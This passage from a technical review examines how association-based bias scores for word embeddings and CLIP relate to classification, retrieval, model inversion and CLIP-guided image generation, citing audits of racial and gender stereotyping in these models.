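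WEAT's respectable results here are compatible with its failure in the classifier experiments. The census comparison within one embedding tests whether WEAT distinguishes occupations such as nursing and carpentry. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether it distinguishes a more biased embedding from a less biased one, judged by the errors of a separately trained system. A measure could do well on the first test and still be useless for the second. The historical comparison involves different embeddings, but it compares them with the labour market, which classifier training does not affect.

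Bommasani and Liang also applied their measure to eight cases in which a debiasing method had lowered the score it targeted. In seven, bias by their measure stayed the same or rose. For example, one method cut the targeted gender score of a GloVe embedding from 0.191 to 0.083, while the score on their measure rose from 0.009 to 0.016. The labour-statistics results give some reason to prefer their measure, but Bommasani and Liang did not check whether any of these embeddings made a trained system's errors less unequal.

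Bommasani and Liang's comparison of GPT-2's training text, internal vectors and generated text shows that internal and output measures of bias can differ widely. In one of the eight comparisons, the vectors' bias score was 0.176 higher than the training text's, but the generated text's score was 0.166 lower than the vectors', only 0.010 above the training text's. Bommasani and Liang suspect that the bias missing from the generated text is dormant. A retraining experiment by Orgad and colleagues gives this some support, because bias that had mostly vanished from a classifier's errors returned when they trained a new final layer.

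## CLIP: association scores against zero-shot classification and retrieval

CLIP is the most favourable case for association scores because people use the model as released to label pictures and search for them, and both tasks rely on the same cosine similarities as an association test. A word embedding has no errors to count until someone trains a classifier on it, and that training weakens the link between an association score and the finished system. Correlations between association scores and task results are much higher for CLIP than for word embeddings, although this is partly because both are calculated from the same similarities.

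### One set of similarities, two tasks

In zero-shot classification the picture is fixed and the labels compete. If I is the picture's vector and T₁ to T_K are the vectors of the label captions, CLIP gives label j the probability

P(j) = exp(cos(I, Tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I, Tₖ)/τ)

and the user takes the most probable label. A new label adds a term to the sum, which lowers the probabilities of all the old labels in the same proportion. It can win pictures from the old labels, but it can't change which of two old labels is ahead.

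In retrieval, CLIP ranks a whole collection by similarity to a fixed query, which can be a caption used to find pictures or a picture used to find text. To measure bias, researchers usually divide a group's share of the top results by its share of the collection and take the logarithm. Two papers can report different skews for the same search because they summarize these log ratios differently. In the invented search for surgeons, women made up half the pool but only 25 percent of the results. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the largest absolute log ratio, which here is 0.69, for the women. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, count only over-representation, which gives 0.41, for the men.

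### Offensive labels and the labels they compete with

OpenAI's own audit of the model, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), used 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP classified each photo under one of FairFace's 14 combinations of race and gender or one of seven added labels, three connected with crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table shows the percentage of photos in each group that received one of the added labels.

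| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of the men and 9.8 percent of the women. It mislabeled people under 20 more often than any other age group, placing about 18 percent in the crime-related classes and 14 percent in the non-human ones.

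The competing labels may partly explain the surprisingly high crime figure for white faces. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP matches white people with the label "white" less readily than it matches other people with the labels for their groups. If the correct label has low similarity to the image, a crime label needs less similarity to outscore it.

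Agarwal and colleagues then added one more label, "child". The share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9 to 13.4 percent. As with the nurse caption in the invented surgeon example, changing the rival labels did not change the association scores, so those scores could not have shown that the new label halved these errors for 10- to 19-year-olds.

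The choice of probability threshold has a similar effect. The team also ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations as labels, and kept every label above a chosen probability. With a threshold of 4 percent, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

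*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) repeated the exercise on standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using one "human being" label and seven offensive ones. OpenAI's CLIP gave nearly 87 percent of the faces an offensive label. The study also compared models trained on two versions of LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. When the training set grew from 400 million pairs to about 2 billion, the average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women's faces, and rose even more for Black men's. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, improved by 1.5 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model trained on more data.

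The problem persists with ordinary labels. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, had a CLIP model choose among 42 occupations for 25,416 photographs. It labelled 78.2 percent of female doctors as nurses and 13.4 percent as doctors, compared with 39.4 percent and 37.2 percent of male doctors. Because even male doctors were slightly more likely to be labelled as nurses than as doctors, the model handles this pair of labels badly for both genders. Gender made a statistically significant difference in 19 of the 42 occupations, and age did in seven.

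### Averages and the top of the list

Hamidieh and colleagues ran an association test and a retrieval test on the same faces. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering areas such as occupation, crime, religion and appearance. They turned each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and computed its similarity to every face in FairFace's training set. For the association test, they used SC-EAT to compare each caption's similarity to one group's faces with its similarity to everyone else's. For the retrieval test, they took the 100 faces nearest to each caption and counted how many belonged to each group.

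The association score depends on average similarities, while a search shows only the highest-ranked results. As an invented example, suppose men's and women's similarities to a caption follow bell curves of equal width, with the men's average half a standard deviation higher. Men then make up about 60 percent of the top half of the list but about 85 percent of the top 0.1 percent, which is roughly 100 results in a collection of this size. If the women's curve is 20 percent wider, d still shows a bias towards men, at about 0.44, but women make up 59 percent of the top 0.1 percent. The association score and the search results can therefore show bias in opposite directions, even though both come from the same similarities.

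Strong associations often showed up in the search results. In OpenCLIP, an open version of the model trained on the larger LAION set, "terrorist" was the crime word closest to Middle Eastern faces, with a score of 1.05, and a search for a terrorist returned mostly Middle Eastern men. In a search for a homemaker, more than half of the 100 faces returned were of Indian women. A test of gender alone would have missed that most of the faces were Indian. Hamidieh and colleagues used the association scores to find the words most tied to each group and the retrieval counts to examine selected words more closely, so their examples don't show how often the two measures agree over the whole list.

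They also compared how evenly four CLIP models spread the 100 retrieved faces over the groups. OpenCLIP was the most even by race and the least even by gender. The reverse was true of a version that other researchers had debiased for gender, and it also linked Middle Eastern men to "terrorist" more strongly than the original did. Someone who checked only the gender score would have judged the debiasing a success.

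### From an association score to 500 retrieved words

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of the two methods in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They studied valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, for six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. They used a smaller and a larger CLIP model from OpenAI, and BLIP-2, a related model from Salesforce.

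Their main experiment starts with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions. About 100 portraits per group were too few, so the team used an image generator to blend pairs of faces from the same group and drew 1,000 images for each. For the text they took some 20,000 English words that people had rated for valence and put each into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". The analysis then has four steps:

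1. For each face, compute SC-EAT against the sentences with the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words.
2. Use the same face as a query and retrieve the 500 nearest of the 20,000 sentences.
3. Average the human valence ratings of the 500 retrieved words.
4. Over the 1,000 faces of a group, compute the rank correlation between the association score and the average rating.

A high correlation means that the faces with the most negative association scores also retrieve the most negative words. Three other experiments change what serves as the query and what the search returns. Two of them use OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, which also includes human ratings of valence.

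| Query | Association score | Retrieval result | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face | Positive against negative words | Average valence of 500 words | 0.81 |
| A group label, such as "Black woman" | Pleasant against unpleasant photographs | Average valence of 500 photographs | 0.78 |
| An OASIS photograph | One group's labels against all groups' labels | That group's share of 500 labels | 0.91 |
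| A word | One group's faces against all groups' faces | That group's share of 500 faces | 0.78 |

The main result is an average correlation of 0.83 ± 0.10 over 114 analyses. Of these, 42 are baselines that test accuracy rather than bias, such as whether a pleasant photograph retrieves pleasant words. Leaving them out barely changes the average, since the four bias experiments in the table average 0.82. The second row deserves less weight than the others because its search returns 500 of only 900 photographs, far more of the collection than people look at in a real image search.

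The correlations vary between groups. When group labels were the queries, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The order can also reverse between experiments. In the baseline that tests whether a group's label retrieves faces from that group, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for white women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers rarely specify that a woman is white, so the models learn little about the phrase "white women", and that the models saw too few mentions of Asian and Black men. Their evidence is word counts from Google's collection of books, which the models were not trained on, so the explanation remains a guess.

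Correlations were also higher in the larger CLIP. With white women's faces as queries, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.88 in the larger. Ghate and colleagues describe this as a risk of scaling, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A higher correlation means that the association score and the search results agree more closely, not that the model is more biased. The closer agreement could arise simply because the larger model encodes pictures and sentences with less noise.

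### Is the agreement built in?

An obvious objection is that both numbers come from the same similarities. Let sᵢ be the similarity between a face and sentence i, and vᵢ the valence of the word in that sentence. The two measures are

- association score: [ mean of sᵢ over the 25 sentences with the highest vᵢ − mean of sᵢ over the 25 with the lowest vᵢ ] / [ standard deviation of sᵢ over those 50 ]
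- retrieval result: mean of vᵢ over the 500 sentences with the highest sᵢ

A positive correlation between the two measures is almost inevitable. Both use the same s and the same v, and the 50 sentences in the first measure are among the 20,000 that the second searches. The shared sentences alone can contribute little to this correlation, because even if all 25 positive ones were retrieved, they would make up only 5 percent of the results. But CLIP tends to give words with related meanings similar vectors, so a face nearer to "happy" will usually be nearer to hundreds of other pleasant words as well, and some of these will enter the top 500.

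Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship is not trivial, since different groups can produce very different correlations. This shows that the two measures are not the same quantity, because every correlation would then be 1. But the correlation could still be partly built in, and it would still vary between groups. For example, if the faces in one group differ less from one another, noise has more influence on their ranking. The baselines strengthen this doubt, because the association score and the retrieval result correlated at 0.84 for very pleasant and very unpleasant OASIS photographs, about the same as for faces. Apparently the score tracks retrieval for pictures in general, and social bias is one instance of this. Repeating the analysis with words sorted by a socially neutral property, such as concreteness, would show how much correlation to expect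 without any bias.

The correlations in the face experiment are also limited because each covers 1,000 faces from a single group, so race and gender do not vary. Something else, such as face shape or picture brightness, must make the score and the retrieved words vary together. Averaged over the face and label experiments, Black women had the most negative association scores (−1.43 on a standardised scale) and Asian women the most positive (1.21), but the within-group correlations do not establish that Black women's faces also retrieve the most negative words. The test in the last row of the table comes closer to what most people mean by bias, because it measures whether words that lie nearer to one group's faces also retrieve more of those faces.

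None of these correlations shows whether a model with a worse score behaves worse than other models, which is what the word-embedding studies tested. Three models would be too few to show this. The 0.83 therefore measures something different from the near-zero correlations that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found.

This agreement can still be useful, even though it is partly built in. When a company searches its photographs with an unmodified CLIP, a score from 50 sentences gives a fair idea of what a search through 20,000 photographs will return, because the embedding is nearly the whole system. But the agreement is weak evidence of predictive validity, because Jacobs and Wallach require an outcome that is not already part of the measure. It also stops applying once developers train further components on top of CLIP. When Ramos and colleagues connected CLIP models to a language model,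 none of the 28 correlations between bias before and after was significant, which is similar to the finding for fine-tuned text models.

### What predicts the association score

A broader comparison of models comes from *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, which Ghate also co-wrote. It applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. Some tests compared social groups by race, gender or age, and others compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, always on pleasantness. A regression on the resulting 3,406 effect sizes found that the choice of training data was the strongest predictor. The type of network, the number of parameters and the number of training pairs had no significant effect. (Ghate and colleagues cite this study as evidence that CLIP models become more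 biased as they scale, which the regression does not support.)

The lowest scores came from models trained on a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. The highest came from models trained on data that a neural network had selected to improve performance. Removing names may explain the low scores, but the study did not test this separately, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

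Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced the link to the data in more detail. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in nearly all of the smaller LAION set. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They then computed SC-EAT for the same words in a CLIP model trained on these image-caption pairs. In a linear fit, the gender proportions explained 71 percent of the variation in the association scores when the test photographs came from LAION, and 57 and 64 percent with two other sets of photographs. The association scores therefore reflect, at least in part, the gender associations in the training data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared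 often enough with pictures of people who were not white.

The 131-model study also compared association scores with average performance on 35 classification and retrieval tasks. Models that performed better had stronger associations between flowers and pleasantness (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and between instruments and pleasantness (0.71 to 0.82). This makes sense, since a model that represents pictures well should reflect people's preference for instruments over weapons. For social groups the pattern was weaker and less regular, so a model's general performance is a poor guide to its social associations. Most correlations for race and all those for age were insignificant. When pictures of men and women were compared with words, the correlation was −0.51, which means that better models tended to associate pleasantness more with men relative to women.

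### Images and text within one model

CLIP has two encoders, so a researcher can run an association test on images alone, on text alone or across the two. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) ran image-only and text-only tests for six types of bias and found that the results differed. The image encoder significantly associated men with careers. The text encoder's significant results were for race and for gender paired with science and the liberal arts. The gender-science effect was large and negative, which by their convention means that the text encoder associated science more with women than with men, the reverse of the stereotype. The image encoder's effect on the same test was small, in the opposite direction and not significant.

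The 131-model study found a similar split for age. Pictures of older people were closer to pleasant pictures, but in text, young people were closer to pleasant words. The study's explanation is that the text test uses old-fashioned first names, which are rare in the training data and may have poor vectors.

CLIP's training makes such mismatches possible. The training objective compares pictures with captions and never compares two pictures or two captions directly, so the similarities within each encoder need not follow the same pattern. Classification and retrieval with captions also use only the similarities between pictures and text. A test on text alone therefore measures distances that these tasks never use, and a low bias score on it does not show that an image search is unbiased. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most debiasing methods for CLIP change only the picture side or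 only the text side, which pulls pictures away from their captions and makes the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

### Generated faces as controlled inputs

All these tests use photographs, which can differ between two groups in more than group membership. If the women in a collection smile more than the men, the effect of smiling may look like an effect of gender. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CausalFace, a set of 18,000 artificial faces. Its makers began with 100 generated faces and produced six versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and three races, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then varied age, smile, lighting and head angle one at a time. Nine people rated each picture to check that changing one feature had not altered the others. This is still an association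 test, since the generated faces are its inputs.

Hausladen and colleagues measured how much closer a face was to a caption such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person" in CLIP's embeddings. The captions came from psychological theories of how people judge strangers on dimensions such as warmth and competence. Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Scores differed more between individual faces within a group than they did because of any single feature, including race and gender. This fits the suspicion that Ghate and colleagues' within-group correlations reflect features of individual faces. Smiling can't explain those correlations, because Ghate and colleagues used faces with neutral expressions.

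Controlling these features also revealed that Black women's faces were at the extremes on most dimensions. They had the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. Their scores also changed with age differently from other groups' scores, with warmth, for example, lowest in middle age. These age patterns did not appear in FairFace or another collection of real photographs, and Hausladen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses had hidden them. The main alternative explanation is that the image generator created the patterns. The researchers did find small differences in brightness between the groups, but six common bias measures gave similar values for the artificial and real faces. They tested only one version of CLIP.

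Ramos and colleagues found that even the ranking of models depends on the pictures. They scored 29 CLIP models by how unevenly they retrieved the correct captions for pictures of men and of women, first on a whole collection and then on five clusters of similar pictures from it. The overall ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked pictures. For the other four clusters, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.29, and none of these four was significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. Some of this may be noise, since a cluster could contain as few as 100 pictures.

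## Inverting CLIP: which gender the model draws for a neutral prompt

All the CLIP tests described so far need a set of photographs, and Ramos and colleagues found that changing the set can change which models look most biased. Inversion needs no photographs because it starts from random noise and searches for an image that matches a caption's embedding. The gender of the person who appears must therefore come from the model, the search procedure or both.

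In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for gender bias. Most of their gender-neutral prompts produced images almost entirely of men, and a few produced images only of women. The direction of these results is informative, but their size is hard to interpret because of how the search works.

### How the search works

Call CLIP's image encoder V and its text encoder T. For a prompt p, the search adjusts the pixels of a picture x to make this quantity as large as possible:

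cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α · TV(x) − β · ‖x‖₁

The first term is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the prompt, where A is a random alteration of the picture. The other two terms are penalties, known as regularisation. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages speckle. The last term discourages extreme pixel values, and α and β set the strength of each penalty. CLIP doesn't change. At each step the program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it.

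Searching for a picture that matches a prompt usually fails to produce a recognisable image if similarity is the only criterion. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes how such a search can reach a nearly perfect match with a picture that looks like noise to people. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in a picture to as few as 512, so a great many pictures share almost the same embedding, including many that show nothing recognisable.

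Random alterations, called augmentations, make this failure less likely. Kazemi and colleagues optimised several copies of the picture at once, rotating each by up to 30 degrees, shifting and rescaling it, changing its colours and, half the time, adding noise. A picture of a student still shows a student when it is tilted, but a pattern that matches the prompt by accident tends to stop matching.

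They also raised the resolution during the search, from 64 by 64 pixels to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and 224 by 224 after 1,800. The search stopped after 3,400 steps. Broad shapes therefore form before the picture has enough pixels for fine detail. Each run starts from different random noise and ends in a different picture, so it makes sense to run the same prompt many times and count the results.

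### Ten prompts, a hundred pictures each

Kazemi and colleagues inverted each of ten prompts 100 times on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. A second version, ViT-B/32, then labelled each picture "man" or "woman". They repeated the procedure with the word "male" or "female" added to each prompt. The table shows how many of each prompt's 100 pictures ViT-B/32 labelled "woman".

| Prompt (shortened) | Neutral | With "male" | With "female" |
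|---|---|---|---|
| Successful student | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Nurse | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Construction worker | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Mechanic | 3 | 1 | 100 |

The prompts that name a gender are the control. The second model's labels matched the prompt for 1,995 of these 2,000 pictures, which shows that the search can produce a female firefighter or a male nurse when the prompt specifies one, and that the second model can tell men from women. The 98 male students therefore can't be the result of a search that produces only men, or of a second model that labels everyone male.

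The results for the six jobs follow familiar stereotypes, but those for status are less expected. There were 4 women among the well-paid workers and 3 among the badly paid ones, whereas a link between men and success should have produced more men among the well-paid. Criminals were men as often as well-paid workers were. This looks more like a male default, in which CLIP draws a man unless the prompt suggests otherwise, than a stereotype about status.

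However, there are two reasons for caution. First, the text encoder may barely distinguish the two prompts about pay, which differ in a single word, so the search may have had nearly the same target both times. Kazemi and colleagues found that CLIP treats a prompt rather like a bag of words. When they inverted a prompt about a big dog chasing a small kitten, they got a big kitten chasing a small dog. Second, when nearly every picture shows a man, a stereotype about status is hard to detect on top of that default. It would have helped to invert "a person" with no job or status, but that was not among the ten prompts.

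### Why a search for the maximum exaggerates

Inversion looks for the image that best matches a prompt rather than a typical example. Suppose the best possible picture of a male student has a similarity of 0.31 to the prompt, and the best picture of a female student has 0.30. A search that always found the maximum would return a man every time, and it would do the same if the best picture of a woman scored 0.20. The share of men would then show the direction of the preference but not its size.

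By comparison, when CLIP computes probabilities with its similarity multiplier at the cap of 100, a difference of 0.01 in similarity gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. Choosing between the two pictures at those odds would produce a man about 73 times in 100.

Real searches don't always find the maximum, so some runs could still end with the other gender. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) inverted the same prompt repeatedly with two newer methods, and the final similarities had standard deviations of about 0.006 and 0.008. Suppose the best scores for men and for women each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.006, and each run draws the gender with the higher score. If men score 0.01 higher on average, about 88 runs in 100 would draw a man, and a gap of 0.02 would raise that to 99. Larger gaps are almost impossible to tell apart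 by counting how many runs draw men.

*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports gaps of this size. On average, pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than those of female ones for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". The second gap is about three times the first, but if the best-scoring pictures of men and women differed by the same amounts, inversion would produce nearly all men for "doctor" and nearly all women for "nurse".

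The search also reaches unusually high similarities. *EPIG* (2026) reports that pictures from a fast image generator have similarities of 0.29 to 0.31 to their prompts. D'Orazio and colleagues ran Kazemi and colleagues' method on captions of everyday scenes and got pictures that averaged 0.61, which they attribute to overfitting to the target embedding. Searches of a photo library don't produce similarities that high, so the gender the search draws at 0.61 may not be the one that scores higher among photographs. The group with the lower average can also supply the best single match, as in the earlier invented example, where women's similarities varied more than men's.

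The step-by-step search may exaggerate the result further. At each step, the program makes whichever small change helps most, without comparing a finished image of a man with one of a woman. A slight advantage for male features in a blurry early picture could therefore settle the gender for the rest of the run. Kazemi and colleagues did not trace at what point in a run the gender was settled.

The same kind of bias can look much milder in search results. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier test in which CLIP searched a photo collection using captions without gendered words, and about 6.4 of the top ten pictures showed men. The comparison is loose, since those captions covered all sorts of scenes and a search can only return what the collection contains. Still, a reader would form a very different impression of the model from 64 percent than from 98 percent.

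Extreme counts can also occur without inversion. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 6,000 pictures from three ordinary image generators. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by their total. They then averaged the results over prompts, so 0 means balance and 1 means that every prompt yields a single gender. On 40 professions, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.907 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.861. The six jobs in Kazemi and colleagues' table would score 0.98, but they are unusually stereotyped.

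The count shows little more than which gender the model favors for each prompt, but the existing controls could show by how much. One could take the pictures made for "successful male student" and "successful female student", measure how similar each set is to the neutral prompt, and report the difference.

### A judge from the same family

The model that labels gender in this experiment is closely related to the model under test. On ordinary generated pictures where people could tell the gender, CLIP matched Lyu and colleagues' hand labels for 97.5 percent of men and 90.2 percent of women. People could not tell the gender in 12.5 percent of the pictures, because there was no visible face, no person or more than one person. CLIP still assigned a gender to all of these because it had no way to abstain.

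At that error rate, two or three out of 100 pictures of men would be labeled "woman". The counts of 1 to 4 in the table could therefore all be labeling errors, and the differences between them are not meaningful.

The judge made far fewer mistakes on the inverted pictures whose prompts named a gender, only five in 2,000. The error rate may be this low only because the search fills a picture with whatever features CLIP responds to, and a second CLIP model probably responds to many of the same ones. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) similarly found that a CLIP-based score rated pictures from Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP text encoder, as better matches to their captions than the real photographs.

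A more serious problem is that the judge may share the stereotypes under test. If it associates nursing with women, it may answer "woman" when the search produces a figure of unclear gender in a nurse's uniform. It may likewise answer "man" for an equally vague figure in a firefighter's helmet. The judge's own stereotypes would then add to the count in the same direction as the ones under test. Prompts that name a gender can't reveal this problem, because their pictures contain plenty of other clues to gender.

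Human labels with a "cannot tell" option would settle the question. Discarding uncertain pictures is a less reliable, automatic method. When Lyu and colleagues kept only the pictures that CLIP labelled with at least 90 percent confidence, they lost 81 percent of the clear pictures and overstated one generator's bias by 27 percent. Their own method first removes pictures that have no clear face or several people, then crops each remaining picture to one person and uses CLIP to label the gender. Its bias scores came within 1.3 percent of those from human labels. However, it still relies on CLIP for the final label, and faces produced by inverting CLIP may be too distorted for the face detector.

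### Content that the prompt did not contain

Inverting CLIP can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Many of the pictures for "a successful female student" showed bras or partial nudity.

Kazemi and colleagues also inverted the names of celebrities and ran Stable Diffusion's safety checker on the results. With OpenAI's CLIP, the checker flagged an average of 66 pictures in 100 for five women and 14 in 100 for four men. The averages were 37 and 11 for a model trained on the smaller LAION set, and 17 and just over 10 for one trained on the larger set. Results varied widely between names, and one of the women had only 9 flagged pictures with OpenAI's model, as few as one of the men. The safety checker uses CLIP embeddings, so the classifier is again related to the models being tested.

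The checker flagged the inverted picture for "a beautiful landscape" in three separate runs. Kazemi and colleagues then compared the embeddings of the prompt and the picture with those of 11,913 common English words, obscenities and names of body parts. The 20 words nearest the prompt were harmless, among them "scenic" and "peaceful", while those nearest the picture were mostly crude insults. The source of this content was not apparent from the words nearest the prompt.

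The search might also introduce gender, as it seems to have introduced the insults. A male student in an inverted picture therefore does not prove that the embedding of "a successful student in university" lies close to words for men. If the search did introduce the gender, an association test and an inversion of the same prompt could give different results without either containing an error.

The word lists are weaker evidence than they look, because the first compares text with text and the second compares a picture with text. D'Orazio and colleagues note that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy slightly different regions, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that CLIP's comparisons of text with text, or of images with images, are misaligned. The words nearest the landscape picture also included "zip" and "upper", which suggests that some are noise. The obvious check would be to list the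 words nearest a real photograph of a landscape, but Kazemi and colleagues report such a check only for a photograph of an actress. Several sexual words were among the 200 nearest to that photograph, so inversion was not the source of the association in that case.

An inverted picture may also contain features that people cannot see. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, used a similar search to alter AI-generated paintings. The changes were almost invisible, with no pixel changing by more than 5 percent of its range, but they moved the paintings a long way along the main direction that separates them from human paintings in CLIP's embeddings. A CLIP judge could respond to such features when it labels a figure's gender, which is one more reason to have people look at the pictures.

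Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a broader doubt about pictures made by optimisation. They found that neural networks process such pictures very differently from natural ones. They also built networks for which such pictures showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network handled normal input. They studied pictures that strongly activate parts of a network, so their work doesn't directly test CLIP inversion, but the pictures are made in much the same way.

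Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally use CLIP to generate pictures this way, and that what appears in an inversion may not appear when CLIP classifies or searches. A male default in one CLIP model also doesn't imply one in image generators generally. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared two commercial generators on prompts such as "an individual". Google's model drew men less than 15 percent of the time. OpenAI's drew over 90 percent men for "a human being" and "an individual", but 72.5 percent women for "someone". If changing one word can reverse a generator's result, inverting CLIP with a single wording per prompt also gives weak evidence of a gender default.

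### Inversion methods since 2025

Later methods produce much better pictures, mainly by adding more guidance to the search. The better pictures make it easier to see who is shown, but each addition can also affect that person's gender.

Fort and Whitaker adjust every resolution from a single pixel up to 224 by 224 at the same time. Their standard version matches three CLIP models at once, so a gender count would describe the three together. They also add extra prompts to improve the style and keep text out of the picture. A bias test could use a single model, which works nearly as well, and leave out the extra prompts. A bigger obstacle is that some CLIP models generate very poor images for no obvious reason. Kazemi and colleagues likewise got worse pictures from models trained on less data. Differences in measured bias between models could therefore reflect how easily each one inverts.

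*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts every search from an almost uniform grey image and limits how much that image can change. With ordinary encoders, the resulting pictures are uninterpretable to people, so the method needs encoders that have been trained further to resist tiny changes in the input. A count of the genders in the pictures would then describe the retrained encoder, which may differ from the one people use.

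Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also retrain the encoder in *LeakyCLIP*, which aims to recover training pictures from their captions and uses Kazemi and colleagues' method as the baseline. They use a formula fitted to 2,000 image-text pairs to bring the caption's embedding closer to an image embedding, and finally clean up the picture with Stable Diffusion. The clean-up receives no prompt and stops if the picture changes too much, which limits how much Stable Diffusion can contribute. For one model, the method closely reconstructed 5.7 percent of the faces it targeted. Such memorisation matters for bias tests as well as for privacy, because a hundred pictures of one memorised person would be weak evidence of how the model depicts students in general.

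D'Orazio and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged but guide the search with existing pictures. They find the caption in a large collection that is closest to the prompt and start from a blurred version of its picture. They also rotate the prompt's embedding towards the image region, using the 256 nearest caption-picture pairs, and pull the result towards eight similar photographs. If the caption closest to "a successful student" belongs to a picture of a man, the search starts from a blurred man, so the gender count would partly measure the collection rather than CLIP.

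In one test, a search for oranges in a bowl started from a picture of a lake. It still produced oranges, although the lake's colours and layout carried over. This result is less reassuring for gender, because a neutral prompt doesn't specify gender the way this prompt specified oranges, so nothing in it would correct a male starting picture.

A plain version of their method avoids the problem by starting from random values and leaving out the rotation and the photographs. Its pictures are less realistic than the full version's but more realistic than Fort and Whitaker's, by the usual measure of how closely a set of pictures resembles real ones, so it is the better candidate for a bias test.

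D'Orazio and colleagues suggest using inversion to expose biases before CLIP goes into larger systems, but neither they, Fort and Whitaker, nor Chen and colleagues counted men and women. No published repeat of the 2024 gender experiment seems to exist. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason, since D'Orazio and colleagues' method takes about 23 seconds per picture on a single graphics card. At that rate, 100 pictures for each of the ten neutral prompts would take less than seven hours.

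## Association tests and CLIP-guided generation run on the same models

Pictures made by inverting CLIP directly are often too distorted to show clearly who is in them. CLIP can instead steer a separate image generator, which draws more recognisable people. Studies by Aylin Caliskan, one of the inventors of WEAT, and several colleagues combine such pictures with association tests of the same or closely related models. The results of the two methods mostly agree, but the generator has learned from its own collection of pictures, so it can add biases that CLIP doesn't have.

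### How CLIP steers a generator

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described a widely used version of this method. VQGAN is a neural network that has learned a vocabulary of small image components and assembles them into pictures. A list of numbers z, called a latent vector, determines which components go where. CLIP compares each picture with the prompt, and the program adjusts z so that the next picture matches better. The quantity to minimise is

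distance(V(A(G(z))), T(p)) + α · mean of zᵢ²

Here G is the generator, which turns z into a picture, and p is the prompt. As in inversion, V and T are CLIP's two encoders and A is the random alterations. The distance depends on the angle between the two embeddings. The last term keeps the numbers in z small, which Crowson and colleagues found makes pictures more coherent. They ran 400 steps per picture, which took about three minutes on a fast graphics card. Neither VQGAN nor CLIP changed during the search.

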